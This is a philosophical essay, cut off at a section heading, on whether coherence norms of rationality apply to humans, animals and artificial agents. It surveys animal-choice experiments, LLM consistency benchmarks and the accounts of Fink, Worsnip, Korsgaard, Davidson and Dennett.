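# Do the norms of coherent rationality apply to humans, animals and artificial agents alike?

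## What is a coherence norm, and what is it to fall under one?

A coherence norm is a requirement on how an agent's attitudes fit together, whatever those attitudes are about. Attitudes here are mental states such as beliefs, preferences and intentions. The most familiar norm forbids believing a claim while also believing its negation. Others forbid having circular preferences, or intending to achieve a goal without intending to take a step one thinks it requires. Philosophers usually illustrate these norms with human beings. Animals and artificial systems sometimes seem to show the same kind of conflict, but it is much less obvious that the norms apply to them.

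Ravi, a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate.

In the autumn of 1997, twelve wild gray jays in an Ontario park hopped into wire tubes to fetch raisins for their winter stores. They favoured one raisin 28 cm inside a tube over two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm over three at 56 cm. A bird with a consistent ranking would then favour the single near raisin over the three distant ones, but none of the twelve reliably did. Three tended to choose the three distant raisins, which would make their preferences circular, but this tendency was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is clearer in insects. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* reports that three of fifteen bees preferred artificial flower A to B,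 B to C and C to D, but also D to A.

The last case is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMa-2 70b, now an old model, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?"

Most people would say that Ravi is irrational. They may hesitate to say the same of the jay and the model, for quite different reasons. The jay may have no preferences in the relevant sense, or its preferences may have changed between one test and the next. Or its preferences may clash, but the bird eats well anyway.

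### The main norms

Five norms come up again and again in the philosophical and decision-theoretic literature.

| Norm | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of belief | One's beliefs can all be true together | Believing that you are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that you have overcooked the eggs |
| Means-end coherence | One intends the means one believes necessary to one's ends | Intending to shop today, believing that this requires getting on your bike now, and not intending to get on it |
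| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Completeness | Of any two options, one prefers one or is indifferent | Having no preference between two job offers, and not being indifferent between them either |
| Probabilism | One's credences obey the axioms of probability | Credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.41 that it will not |

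A credence is the strength of a belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Under the axioms of probability, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. Since exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" must be true, the two credences have to sum to 1, but in the table they sum to 1.01.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves completeness out of its inventory, and completeness does differ from the other four norms. As the table illustrates them, those norms rule out a clash, whereas someone who violates completeness lacks an attitude. This lack is easy to confuse with indifference, but one way to tell them apart is to add a small bonus to one of the job offers. An indifferent person will now prefer the improved offer, while a person with a gap in her preferences may still have no preference. Decision theorists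 want completeness because without it no single numerical scale can capture everything an agent prefers, but that limit on the scale does not obviously make the undecided job-seeker irrational.

Even the norm that beliefs be consistent needs qualifying. Some contradictions can be found only through a long proof, and it seems harsh to call a person irrational for missing one. In the preface paradox, an author believes each claim in her book but also believes, as she writes in the preface, that the book surely contains a mistake. She can see that her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she still seems sensible. Philosophers disagree about whether she breaks a genuine norm or whether the norm, properly stated, allows her beliefs.

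A further dispute concerns what a norm demands of an agent who is already in breach. Ava, an environmental activist gone astray, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life, and she does not intend to do it. Believing that one ought to do something without intending to do it is akrasia, or weakness of will, which many philosophers count as incoherent. Write $B$ for her belief that she ought to, $I$ for the intention and $R(\dots)$ for "rationality requires that". The norm then has two readings:

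- narrow scope: $B \rightarrow R(I)$
- wide scope: $R(B \rightarrow I)$

On the narrow reading, Ava's belief is enough to require her to intend mass killing, but on the wide reading she can comply equally well by dropping the belief. This is a strong reason to prefer the wide reading, though defenders of the narrow one can fairly reply that giving up a judgement merely because one lacks the will to act on it seems less rational than following through. On the wide reading, a coherence norm forbids having the belief without the intention, and which of the two should change depends on evidence and other reasons.

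All of this concerns attitudes that an agent holds at one moment. Philosophers call such norms synchronic, and contrast them with diachronic norms, which govern change over time. The best-known diachronic norm is conditionalization. On learning some evidence $E$ and nothing more, an agent should set its new credence in a hypothesis $H$ to its old credence in $H$ given $E$:

$$Cr_{new}(H) = Cr_{old}(H \mid E) = \frac{Cr_{old}(H \text{ and } E)}{Cr_{old}(E)}$$

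Suppose that before opening the curtains you have credence 0.4 that there are dark clouds, and 0.3 that there are dark clouds and rain. If you then see dark clouds, your credence in rain should become 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Diachronic norms, which govern how attitudes change over time, are more controversial than synchronic norms, which govern attitudes at a single time. Someone who goes to bed with credence 0.75 in a claim and wakes with 0.2, having learned nothing, may be coherent at each moment, and some epistemologists hold that the change violates no norm on belief.

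Each jay met the three pairings in separate tests, whereas transitivity is usually stated as a norm on preferences held at the same time. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes other experiments in which researchers produced apparent violations by changing only the animals' energetic state, and eliminated them by removing differences in state. A hungry animal and a sated one may want different things without either being incoherent. Cyclical choices are therefore weak evidence of cyclical preferences until the experimenter has held the animal's condition fixed.

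### Structural and substantive rationality

An agent is structurally rational if its attitudes cohere with one another, and substantively rational if it responds correctly to its reasons or evidence. An agent can easily be structurally rational without being substantively rational. For example, a man who stakes his life savings on a horse race, or who believes in astrology, may have coherent attitudes even though he lacks good reason for them.

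The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several marks by which to recognise a structural judgement. It typically concerns a combination of attitudes, and each member of the combination may be fine alone. Suppose that your evidence about some claim is loose enough to permit a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61. It then permits either 0.4 or 0.39 in the claim's negation. Each of the four numbers is permissible, yet 0.61 together with 0.4 breaks probabilism. (There may be exceptions to this mark. The philosopher John Broome thinks that a single belief in an outright contradiction, of the form "p and not p", is structurally irrational by itself.)

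An outsider can also spot the fault without taking sides on the attitudes involved. A left-liberal may think Ravi is right about income taxes, an anarcho-capitalist may think he is right about taxes in general, and a third person may have no view, but they can all agree that he should not hold both beliefs. The outsider doesn't need to know the agent's circumstances either. Whether it is wise for you to aim at medical school depends on your information about your chances, the costs and how much you would enjoy being a doctor. But if you intend to go, believe that you must take the entrance exam, and do not intend to take it, an outsider can spot the fault without knowing any of this.

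The remaining mark of structural judgements is that they are formal, meaning that they abstract, at least to some degree, from what the attitudes are about. For example, believing $p$ and believing not-$p$ is a fault whether $p$ concerns taxes or seabirds.

Together these marks seem to suggest that coherence norms hold for any agent. If an observer can detect the fault knowing only that something intends an end, believes a means necessary and does not intend the means, then the observer apparently need not know whether it is a person, a crow or a program. Substantive judgements are harder to apply across different kinds of agent, since different creatures have different evidence and different things are good for them.

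But the inference has a gap, because a rule can be formal and still bind only some beings. The rules of chess apply whatever the players are thinking about and wherever they sit, but they bind only those who are playing chess. So the formality of coherence norms removes one obstacle to their holding universally, but doesn't show that they do. An account of why anything is subject to these norms at all could close the gap, and philosophers have several rival accounts.

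A second reason for caution is that some of the qualifications philosophers attach to the norms refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the abilities of human minds. Philosophers excuse us for missing a contradiction that takes a long proof to find, for taking a little time to adjust our attitudes to news, and for not believing every trivial consequence of what we believe. An agent that could run the proof in a millisecond would seem to have less of an excuse for missing the contradiction. So the norm may be the same for every agent while the allowances differ between kinds of agent.

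### Arational, irrational, and two senses of "rational"

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of failing to be rational. In the paper's example, a toaster is arational because norms of rationality do not apply to it, so it cannot violate them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms do apply to her and she violates them.

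In *Why Think?*, De Sousa (2012) draws the same line. On his account, when Aristotle's tradition calls humans rational animals, the contrast is with arational things, so humans count as rational precisely because they are capable of irrationality. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, De Sousa calls this descriptive sense of the word "categorial", as against the normative sense, in which "rational" is praise. A sunflower is arational. It turns towards the sun because blue light makes the cells on the shady side of its stem expand. The movement looks like the pursuit of a goal, but if a sunflower didn't turn, we would not say that it intended an end and neglected the means.

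"Rational" is ambiguous in another way, and the animal and machine cases depend on which sense is meant. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a deflationary sense from a representational one. A system is rational in the deflationary sense if it does what it is supposed to do, regardless of how. It is rational in the representational sense if its behaviour arises in the proper way from internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs and aims.

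Neither success nor coherence guarantees the other. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal maximizing its rate of food gain can choose intransitively, because its current options carry information about the near future. One of them may soon disappear, or a better one may soon return. Such an animal does as well as it could and is thinly rational, although its choices violate transitivity if we naively read them as a ranking of foods. The animal may instead be ranking foods in a setting, in which case its choices may not violate transitivity. Conversely, a man who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can fly has consistent beliefs, but he could die if he acted on them by jumping out of a window.

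The language model's two answers about the albatross look bad in the thin sense, since a system for answering questions should not give conflicting answers. Whether they are irrational in the representational sense depends on whether the model has beliefs behind them. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, although it seems dubious that the dictionary knows anything. A dictionary with two conflicting entries is a poor one, but it is still arational.

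### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who discuss whether an animal or a machine is "coherent" may be claiming that a coherence norm applies to the agent, that the agent does or will satisfy the norm, or that we should build agents to satisfy it. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

As Ravi shows, we can infer little about whether an agent will comply with a norm from the fact that the norm applies to it. Some philosophers even hold that a genuine requirement must be possible to violate, so a being that could not break a norm would not fall under it. Compliance doesn't show that a norm applies either. A pocket calculator never gives two answers to the same sum, but this is no reason to think it is subject to norms on belief.

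Whether an agent satisfies a norm is largely an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it in language models. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 sets of yes-or-no style questions, each containing an original question and four rewordings that either preserve the answer or reverse it in a known way. They put these to several models in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered both the original question and its plain negation correctly in 98.6% of cases, so the albatross blunder had become rare. It answered all five versions correctly in 86.6% of cases. It did worst on sets with stacked negations, getting every version right in half of them. Overall, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini got all five versions right in 60.3% of cases, and o4-mini, which OpenAI optimized for reasoning, did so in 96.9%.

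These figures mix coherence with correctness, because Gu and Chen count a family of questions as consistent only if every answer in it is right. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and its score on those families fell from 92% to 20%. A model that wrongly withheld judgement on all five versions of a question would be coherent but mistaken, and it would fail this test. The scores therefore understate how often each model's answers agree with one another, and the headline figures do not show by how much.

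The claim that an agent *will* satisfy the norms can also be a forecast. For example, one might predict that capable agents will become coherent because incoherent ones are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Such a forecast could be true of systems that have no beliefs or aims in the representational sense, as long as they behave as if they did.

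Whether to build agents that satisfy the norms depends on what we want from them. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, trained models further to make their answers more consistent, partly because a consistent model is easier to check. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes an earlier method that left the model unchanged and added a memory of its past answers, called BeliefBank. A separate solver for logical constraints searched that memory for answers that clashed with the rest and flipped them. We can find such a device useful without thinking that the model was ever irrational, just as we can want a database to reject conflicting entries. And if the model does have beliefs, it is not clear that flipping entries in an external memory makes those beliefs more coherent.

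## What makes an agent subject to a coherence norm?

Philosophers who write about coherence norms have argued at length about what the norms demand, and much less about who falls under them. John Broome, who drew up a list of norms that many others start from, at first wrote as if they applied to everything there is. He later restricted them to beings capable of rationality. Julian Fink, in *A constitutive account of ‘rationality requires’* (2014), complains that most theories ignore this question or oversimplify it, and he offers an answer of his own. It has several rivals, and five cases help to tell them apart:

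- a toaster
- a newborn infant, who presumably has some attitudes, though it is hard to say which
- a cat that wants the fish on the kitchen counter, has learned that the chair is the only way up, and makes no move towards the chair
- a chess program with one record that puts a white bishop on a certain square and another that lists the square as empty
- a planning robot with the goal of delivering a parcel to the third floor, a stored entry to the effect that it must schedule the lift now or fail, and a plan with no lift in it

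The last three look incoherent when described like this. But the descriptions contain words such as "wants", "learned" and "goal", and part of the dispute is whether those words are literally true of a cat or a machine.

### Capacities

The simplest answer comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny's remark that rationality "requires whatever is necessary for coherence". Taken as an analysis, this means that rationality requires you to do something if and only if you could not be fully coherent without doing it.

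Fink points out that this analysis subjects far too many things to the norm. Nothing can have coherent attitudes unless it has a mind and can think in propositions, so the analysis would require everything to have a mind, and even carpets and lighthouses would violate the norm. Yet a violation ought to have some consequence for the one who commits it, such as revealing a malfunction, pushing her towards judging that she has conclusive reason to change, or exposing her to fair criticism. A carpet's lack of a mind could not have any of these consequences.

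On a more cautious version of the analysis, whatever rationality requires of you is necessary for your being coherent, but the converse need not hold. Fink rejects this too. He imagines Fiona, who has a stroke and can no longer draw some inferences she once found easy. A requirement that presupposed this ability no longer applies to her, and she may now be fully coherent without meeting it. So what rationality requires of a person depends on her capacities, which she can gain or lose. In another of his examples, the newborn Lena is not yet under any requirement, because she lacks the concept of a conclusive reason and could not understand a criticism.

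Capacities can also come one at a time. Jack has a good grasp of truth but cannot understand how means relate to ends, and Jill is the reverse. Fink concludes that rationality forbids Jack to believe contradictions but doesn't require him to intend the means to his ends, while for Jill it is the other way about. (He admits that the example is artificial, since understanding means probably takes some grasp of truth.)

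His own analysis builds these capacities in. Rationality requires you to X if and only if:

1. you have certain rational capacities, and
2. the fact that you have them and do not X necessarily explains why you are less than fully coherent.

An explanation is necessary, in Fink's sense, if nothing one could add to the situation would undo it. If Anna is 195 cm tall and Ben is 190 cm, those two facts explain why Anna is taller, whatever else is true. Laziness may explain why someone fails to intend the means to her ends, but it need not have that effect, so rationality does not forbid laziness. The explanation must also contain nothing irrelevant. Otherwise one could add a wish for ice cream to a contradictory belief and derive a spurious requirement about ice cream. The toaster is excluded because it has no degree of coherence, so there is no shortfall to explain.

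The second condition depends on what "coherent" means. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if it is fulfilled. Fink calls a set of attitudes objectively incoherent if they cannot all succeed together. But this is not enough for irrationality. Someone who thinks that a thing can be two colours at once may believe that a book cover is entirely red and entirely blue. Her beliefs cannot both be true, yet she need not be irrational. Fink therefore calls your attitudes subjectively incoherent if they cannot all succeed together and your rational capacity disposes you to avoid such a combination, but the disposition fails on this occasion.

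The disposition has to be of the right kind. Fink's character Feelgood reliably avoids contradictory beliefs, but only because they make her feel irritated and insecure. She doesn't grasp that two such beliefs can't both be true. If she ends up with contradictory beliefs anyway, she breaks no requirement.

Feelgood is a person, but a chess program could easily be like her. Suppose a program deletes duplicate entries for a square to save memory, and this happens to remove most clashes. The deletions have nothing to do with the fact that a square cannot be both occupied and empty, so on Fink's account the program is exempt from the coherence norm. Another program might compare its records because they cannot both be right, and correct whichever is out of date. The planning robot may resemble this second program if it has a routine that checks whether the plan would achieve the goal and repairs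 the plan when it would not.

Fink's account is less definite here than it looks, because he sometimes describes rational capacity as conceptual understanding, for example of negation, and sometimes as just a set of dispositions triggered by a clash between attitudes. In human adults the two mostly go together, but the robot, and perhaps the cat, could have the dispositions without the understanding. Fink's final definition is in terms of dispositions, so the norms would probably apply to the robot. But he exempts Lena because she could not understand a criticism, and that reason would exempt the robot too. He does allow in a footnote that computers might be rational, but only to say that his argument about carpets would still hold if they were.

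The account also implies that losing a capacity can make you fully coherent, an odd consequence that Fink accepts in the human case. An engineer could therefore make the robot fully coherent by deleting the routine that checks its plans. It seems fair that the robot would then fall under fewer requirements, much as we ask less of a small child, but it is harder to believe that its states would fit together any better.

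### What one gives up on noticing the clash

Alex Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?* (2018), starts from the attitudes themselves. A set of attitudes is incoherent, on his account, if and only if anyone who holds them has a disposition to give up at least one of them under conditions of full transparency, and this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. Full transparency means that the agent knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without self-deception and without keeping them in separate compartments of her mind. ("Attitudes" here includes missing ones, so forming an intention that one lacked also counts as giving something up.)

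Suppose you intend to be the one who tells a friend that her partner is cheating, and you believe that the only way is to call her today. You might still fail to form the intention to call, perhaps because you never think of both things at once. But suppose you said aloud that you absolutely intend to tell her, that calling today is the only way, and that you have no intention whatsoever of calling. Worsnip thinks this sounds like a joke because anyone who could say it sincerely would only wish to tell the friend, not really intend to. Unlike a wish, an intention cannot persist once a person clearly recognizes that she is not following through on it.

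He treats circular preferences the same way. A philosopher deciding how to spend his Saturday prefers working on his article to volunteering, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on his article. He can maintain these preferences as long as he compares the options two at a time. Once he has all three vividly in mind, he will feel pressure to revise them, and if he doesn't, they were never all-things-considered preferences.

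Now suppose that the planning robot has no such disposition. Its diagnostic routine displays the goal, the entry about the lift and the gap in the plan, and the robot carries on as before. Worsnip's account leaves two ways to describe this. Perhaps the display falls short of full transparency, in which case the robot could still be incoherent. Or the display is enough, and then the robot doesn't really intend to deliver the parcel. It has escaped the norm, but only by lacking the attitude that the norm governs. A machine that has beliefs and intentions and yet lies beyond the reach of coherence norms is, on this account, impossible. (Worsnip connects this with Donald Davidson's claim that we can interpret a being as having beliefs only if we assume that it is rational.)

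The cat and the infant are harder to classify. Full transparency requires beliefs about one's own attitudes, and they may have none. We could still say that the cat is disposed to revise its attitudes if they became transparent to it, but if they never can, it is not obvious what would make this true. Worsnip says that all agents must have the disposition, though his examples are adult humans and he explains the definition in terms of "human agents".

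Worsnip relaxes the account in one respect. He accepts that people sometimes judge with perfect clarity that they ought to do something and still don't intend to do it, and that this is incoherent. But he says that incoherence comes in degrees, and that a milder incoherence goes with a weaker disposition to resolve it, which other factors can block. A machine that usually but not always resolves its incoherence could then have attitudes too.

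*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) raises a more basic objection. People who notice that they hold contradictory beliefs see that something has to change, and they reason about what. They don't just lose one of the beliefs automatically, the way the thought of snow may bring on the thought of Christmas. If seeing the incoherence explains the disposition to revise, then the disposition cannot also explain what incoherence is. The objection doesn't apply to Worsnip's 2021 book, which makes only the more modest claim that the disposition is a mark of incoherent states and can be used to test for them.

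### Whether the attitudes could all succeed

*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* proposes a definition of coherence based on whether mental states can be satisfied together. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the agent carries it out. Given a partial description of an agent's mental states at some time, those states are coherent if and only if there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied and the description is still true of the agent.

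The last clause deals with missing attitudes. The robot illustrates this if we treat its goal as an intention and its entry about the lift as a belief. In any world where the robot delivers the parcel and the entry is true, the robot has scheduled the lift. No possible world therefore combines these with a plan that leaves out the lift, so the robot's present states are incoherent. If the entry had implied only that the robot would need the lift at some point, the omission would be harmless, because the robot could schedule the lift later. The chess program is a simpler case, because a square can't be both occupied and empty in any possible world.

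This definition does not mention capacities or self-knowledge, so infants, cats and machines can all be incoherent as soon as they have attitudes that cannot all be satisfied. But it leaves open whether an infant falls under a norm against incoherence. The definition comes close to what Fink calls objective incoherence, and one could combine the two accounts. Joint satisfiability would then determine what counts as a clash, and capacities would determine who is answerable for it. This would remove the oddity about the engineer, because deleting the checking routine would release the robot from the norm without making its states clash any less.

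The account works less well for preferences and desires. To explain why circular preferences are incoherent, the paper assumes that preferring A to B involves judging that A is better, all things considered. Three such judgements in a circle cannot all be true. But a cat that picks tuna over chicken may make no judgement about what is better, and then it is unclear what would satisfy its preference. The paper allows a person to want both to leave a party and to stay if each desire serves a further one, such as being rested or having fun, and both further desires could be satisfied together in some other situation. If she wants both to leave and to stay for their own sake, the paper counts her as incoherent, unless we say that a desire is satisfied whenever its object really is desirable. If we don't say this, a cat that simply wants to be in and out at once is incoherent too, which seems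 harsh.

Weakness of will is also a problem for the definition. Suppose you believe you ought to apologise but don't intend to. Your belief can be true, and so satisfied, even if you never form the intention, so the definition doesn't count this combination as incoherent. The paper suggests either denying that it is incoherent or adding that judging that you ought to do something involves intending to do it.

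### Reasons instead of coherence

Kolodny, and later Benjamin Kiesewetter in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017) and Errol Lord in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), hold that coherence norms have no separate authority. On their view, as Daoust summarises it in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence* (2023), an incoherent agent has always also failed to respond correctly to the reasons it has. Part of the motivation is that we rarely deliberate about coherence. Someone deciding what to believe about taxes thinks about taxes, not about whether her beliefs will be coherent.

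Lord's treatment of weakness of will shows how the reduction works. Ava, the activist from the previous section, believes that she ought to extinguish all human life but doesn't intend to. If she lacks sufficient reason for the belief, the belief is her mistake. If she has sufficient reason for it, then, Lord argues, that reason is decisive for both the belief and the intention, so her mistake is the missing intention. Either way, she has failed to respond to a reason, and we don't need a further norm to explain what is wrong with her.

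The argument is most open to attack at the step from "sufficient" to "decisive", which assumes that evidence never permits more than one attitude. In the previous section's example, the evidence permitted a credence of 0.61 in a claim and a credence of 0.4 in its negation, but holding both was incoherent. Lord replies that when evidence is less than fully clear, it only seems to permit more than one attitude, and one should suspend judgement. If he is wrong, at least some coherence norms do not reduce to reasons.

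A related proposal, which Fink develops from remarks by Derek Parfit, is that what rationality requires of you depends on the reasons you *would* have if your beliefs were true. Fink objects that this gives the wrong results for exactly the people who need a coherence norm. Suppose you are going sailing in Oslo and believe both that it is 25 degrees and that it is minus 5. These beliefs cannot both be true, so if we consider them together, anything follows from them. If we consider them one at a time, the proposal implies that rationality requires you to intend to wear your summer jacket and also to intend not to.

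For the five cases, the reduction replaces the question of who is subject to coherence norms with the question of who has reasons and can respond to them. The toaster plainly does not, and the infant can probably respond to few reasons. A dog in the yard seems to be a reason for the cat to stay indoors, though one might doubt that the cat responds to it *as* a reason. The machines are the hardest cases. There is a reason for somebody to get the parcel to the third floor, but it may be the customer's reason rather than the robot's. If only beings with something at stake have reasons, the robot is exempt from coherence norms however badly its states conflict.

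### Norms that come with being an agent

Constitutivists think the norms come from what it is to act. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard compares actions with houses. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and nobody needs an outside reason to judge it by that standard, because sheltering people is part of what it is to be a house. Similarly, she argues, to act is to make yourself the author of what you do, and you cannot do this without principles such as taking the means to your ends. Anything that acts can therefore be judged by the standards of action. Korsgaard counts animals as agents, but she thinks that instinct supplies their principles and that only a being that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it needs the principles of reason.

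The rules of chess bind only those who play, but Korsgaard thinks we cannot opt out of agency. If she is right, this would fill the gap that the comparison with chess left open in the previous section.

David Enoch attacked this idea in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagines a shmagent, a being much like an agent but without the aim that is supposed to be essential to agency. He asks why one should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent, even if every agent must aim at constituting itself. Similarly, learning that checkmate is the aim of chess gives you no reason to pursue it unless you have some reason to play.

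Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency is not like chess, because anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating, and so already exercising agency. Enoch answered in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that this shows at most that we can't escape being agents, since a person who could never leave a chess game might still have no reason to win it.

Enoch seems right that being unable to stop doing something is different from having a reason to do it well. But his objection concerns the authority of the norms, not which agents they apply to. A constitutivist can concede that the shmagent has no reason to reform and still maintain that the norms apply to all agents, though this narrows the meaning of "agent". Engineers could build a planning robot whose goals guide it much as intentions guide us, except that nothing in its design makes a goal without a plan count as a failure. The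 constitutivist would have to call this robot a shmagent. Ferrero's reply is also weaker here, because the engineers do stand outside the robot and can choose whether to build an agent or a shmagent.

In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Olof Leffler (2024) extends the worry from agency to rationality by asking why one should be rational rather than "shmational", which means following a slightly different standard. It isn't enough to answer that deliberation is inescapable, because a being might still deliberate under a standard that, for instance, forbids contradictory beliefs but lets it have an end for a day or two without intending the means. Constitutivists need to show that such a being would not really be deliberating, or would not really have ends, which brings their view close to Worsnip's.

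### Conflicting norms

All these accounts assume that an agent can satisfy the norms it falls under. Heinzelmann argues in *Rationality is not coherence* that this is sometimes impossible on Broome's version of the norms. Agamemnon believes that he ought to sacrifice his daughter, $O(s)$, and that he ought to refrain, $O(\neg s)$. These beliefs do not contradict each other, as $O(s)$ and $\neg O(s)$ would. But one norm requires him to intend whatever he believes he ought to do, so he must have two opposed intentions, which another norm forbids. He can comply with both norms only by giving up a belief, even if both beliefs are well supported.

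Her other example involves a norm that intentions should persist until one reconsiders them. A dieter believes at lunchtime that she ought to skip dessert that evening, but gives in and orders it. She also believes that she ought not to reconsider, since changing the order would offend her host. By dinnertime, one norm requires her to intend to skip dessert. The norm of persistence requires her to keep intending to eat it or to reconsider, which she believes she ought not to do.

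Heinzelmann concludes that rationality is better understood as responsiveness to reasons, since an agent can fail to respond to some reasons and still be fully rational. One could answer the dieter's case with a smaller change, by weakening the norm of persistence. Agamemnon's case is more troubling because it relies only on norms that most coherence theorists accept. But it doesn't show that the norms fail to apply to him, since he could be subject to conflicting norms just as a citizen can be subject to conflicting laws. If he has *conclusive* reason on each side, it is not clear that a theory of reasons leaves him blameless either.

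Daoust also questions whether the norms have anything in common. He counts at least 25 proposed requirements, with separate origins: transitivity comes from decision theory, probabilism from Bayesian epistemology, and the norm against weakness of will from Aristotelian ethics. If intentions come in degrees, as some philosophers now think, there may be further norms on those degrees. Daoust thinks it right to look for a feature that unites all the norms, but doubts that anyone has found it. Joint satisfiability is one of the more promising candidates, but it covers weakness of will only with an extra assumption. If there is no uniting feature, we have to ask separately whether each norm applies to the cat or the robot, as Fink already does for Jack and Jill.

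The table applies each account to the five cases. Where the verdict depends on a further fact, it gives that fact.

| Account | Toaster | Newborn infant | Cat | Chess program | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacities (Fink) | Exempt | Exempt until she gains the capacities | Subject to whichever norms it has the capacity for | Exempt if it removes clashes only to save memory | Subject if a disposition to repair clashes is enough without understanding |
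| Disposition to revise (Worsnip) | Exempt | Unclear if she cannot have beliefs about her attitudes | Unclear for the same reason | Has no beliefs if it leaves a fully transparent clash alone | Has no intention if it leaves a fully transparent clash alone |
| *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* | Cannot be incoherent | Incoherent if her attitudes cannot all be satisfied | The same, but unclear for preferences | Incoherent if its records are beliefs | Incoherent if its goal is an intention and its entry a belief |
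| Reduction to reasons (Kiesewetter, Lord) | Exempt | Subject to the few reasons within her reach | Subject if it can respond to reasons | Exempt unless it has reasons of its own | Exempt unless it has reasons of its own |
| Constitutivism (Korsgaard) | Exempt | Exempt until she can step back from her impulses | Acts, but on instinct | Exempt unless it is a reflective agent | Exempt unless it is a reflective agent |

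## How incoherent can something be and still have beliefs and aims?

Several verdicts on the chess program and the planning robot depended on whether their records count as beliefs and their goals as intentions. Some philosophers think we cannot settle this without considering how coherent those states are. On their view, states that fit together badly enough are not beliefs or aims. A system with no coherence would then be arational, like the toaster, rather than extremely irrational.

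### Davidson on interpretation

Donald Davidson reached this view by asking how one person can work out what another thinks. Suppose a friend tells us that a certain woman believes it is raining. We then learn that she expects the washing on the line to dry, doesn't think that rain is wet, and sees no connection between rain and clouds. Each discovery makes it harder to maintain that her belief is about rain. *The Normativity of Intentionality* explains that Davidson relies on two principles. The content of a mental state depends on its links with other mental states, and having a mind means having a network of such states that is mostly coherent. So we can credit her with one belief only if we credit her with many, most of which fit together.

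Interpreters can judge what fits only by their own standards. Davidson didn't think this made the result subjective. In her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell explains that it would be subjective only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like, and he thought we have none.

People deceive themselves and act against their own judgement, and Davidson wrote several essays on how this is possible. He distinguished believing a contradiction from believing each of two contradictory claims while keeping them apart. For example, a man may believe that he is seriously ill and also believe that he is healthy. His wish to be well causes the second belief but gives him no reason to think it true. Davidson suggested that a mind can contain several semi-independent structures of beliefs and desires, which may clash even though each is coherent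 enough to interpret.

Alan Turing proposed that a computer can think if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Davidson objected that such answers, however coherent, show only that the machine has the syntax of the language right. To find out whether it means anything by its words, an interpreter must observe what in their shared world causes it to produce them. The machine must also have a history of dealing with objects and with other speakers. Because he tied thought to communication, Davidson also denied that animals without language can think. On his view, a thermostat has no beliefs, since it has nothing like a network of them. The planning robot's entry about the lift may likewise represent information that the robot itself does not have, even if the entry fits well with the rest of its plan.

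### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who introduced the idea of an intentional system in *Intentional Systems* (1971), is more willing to credit machines with beliefs and aims. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics, or by assuming that it will work as designed. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes a third strategy, the intentional stance, which treats a thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires, given those beliefs. A chess computer usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so assuming that it wants to win rules out most of them.

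Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a believer in the fullest sense. This does not make everything a believer, on his view. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to suit.

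Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, but only as a minimal case. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its states to heat. Suppose engineers give it a way to see when occupants are shivering, enough geography to conclude that it is somewhere cold when it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel. As they add these abilities, there are fewer things other than room temperature that the device could regulate, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about heat. Household robots are further along the same continuum, and people are further still. Dennett thinks there is no point on it at which real belief suddenly begins.

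Jonathan Bennett would exclude the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he points out that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli, and that no single chemical explanation covers them all. Saying "it wants food" therefore identifies something these cases have in common that physiology would miss. A thermostat has one simple mechanism, and saying that it wants something adds nothing to a description of that mechanism. The planning robot would do better on this test if it took the lift, used a ramp or asked a porter, depending on which would get the parcel upstairs.

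Dennett's strategy is to start by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. We then weaken this assumption as the agent's behaviour requires. Since nobody is perfectly rational, we need to know how irrational an agent can be and still have beliefs.

### Some inferences, but not all

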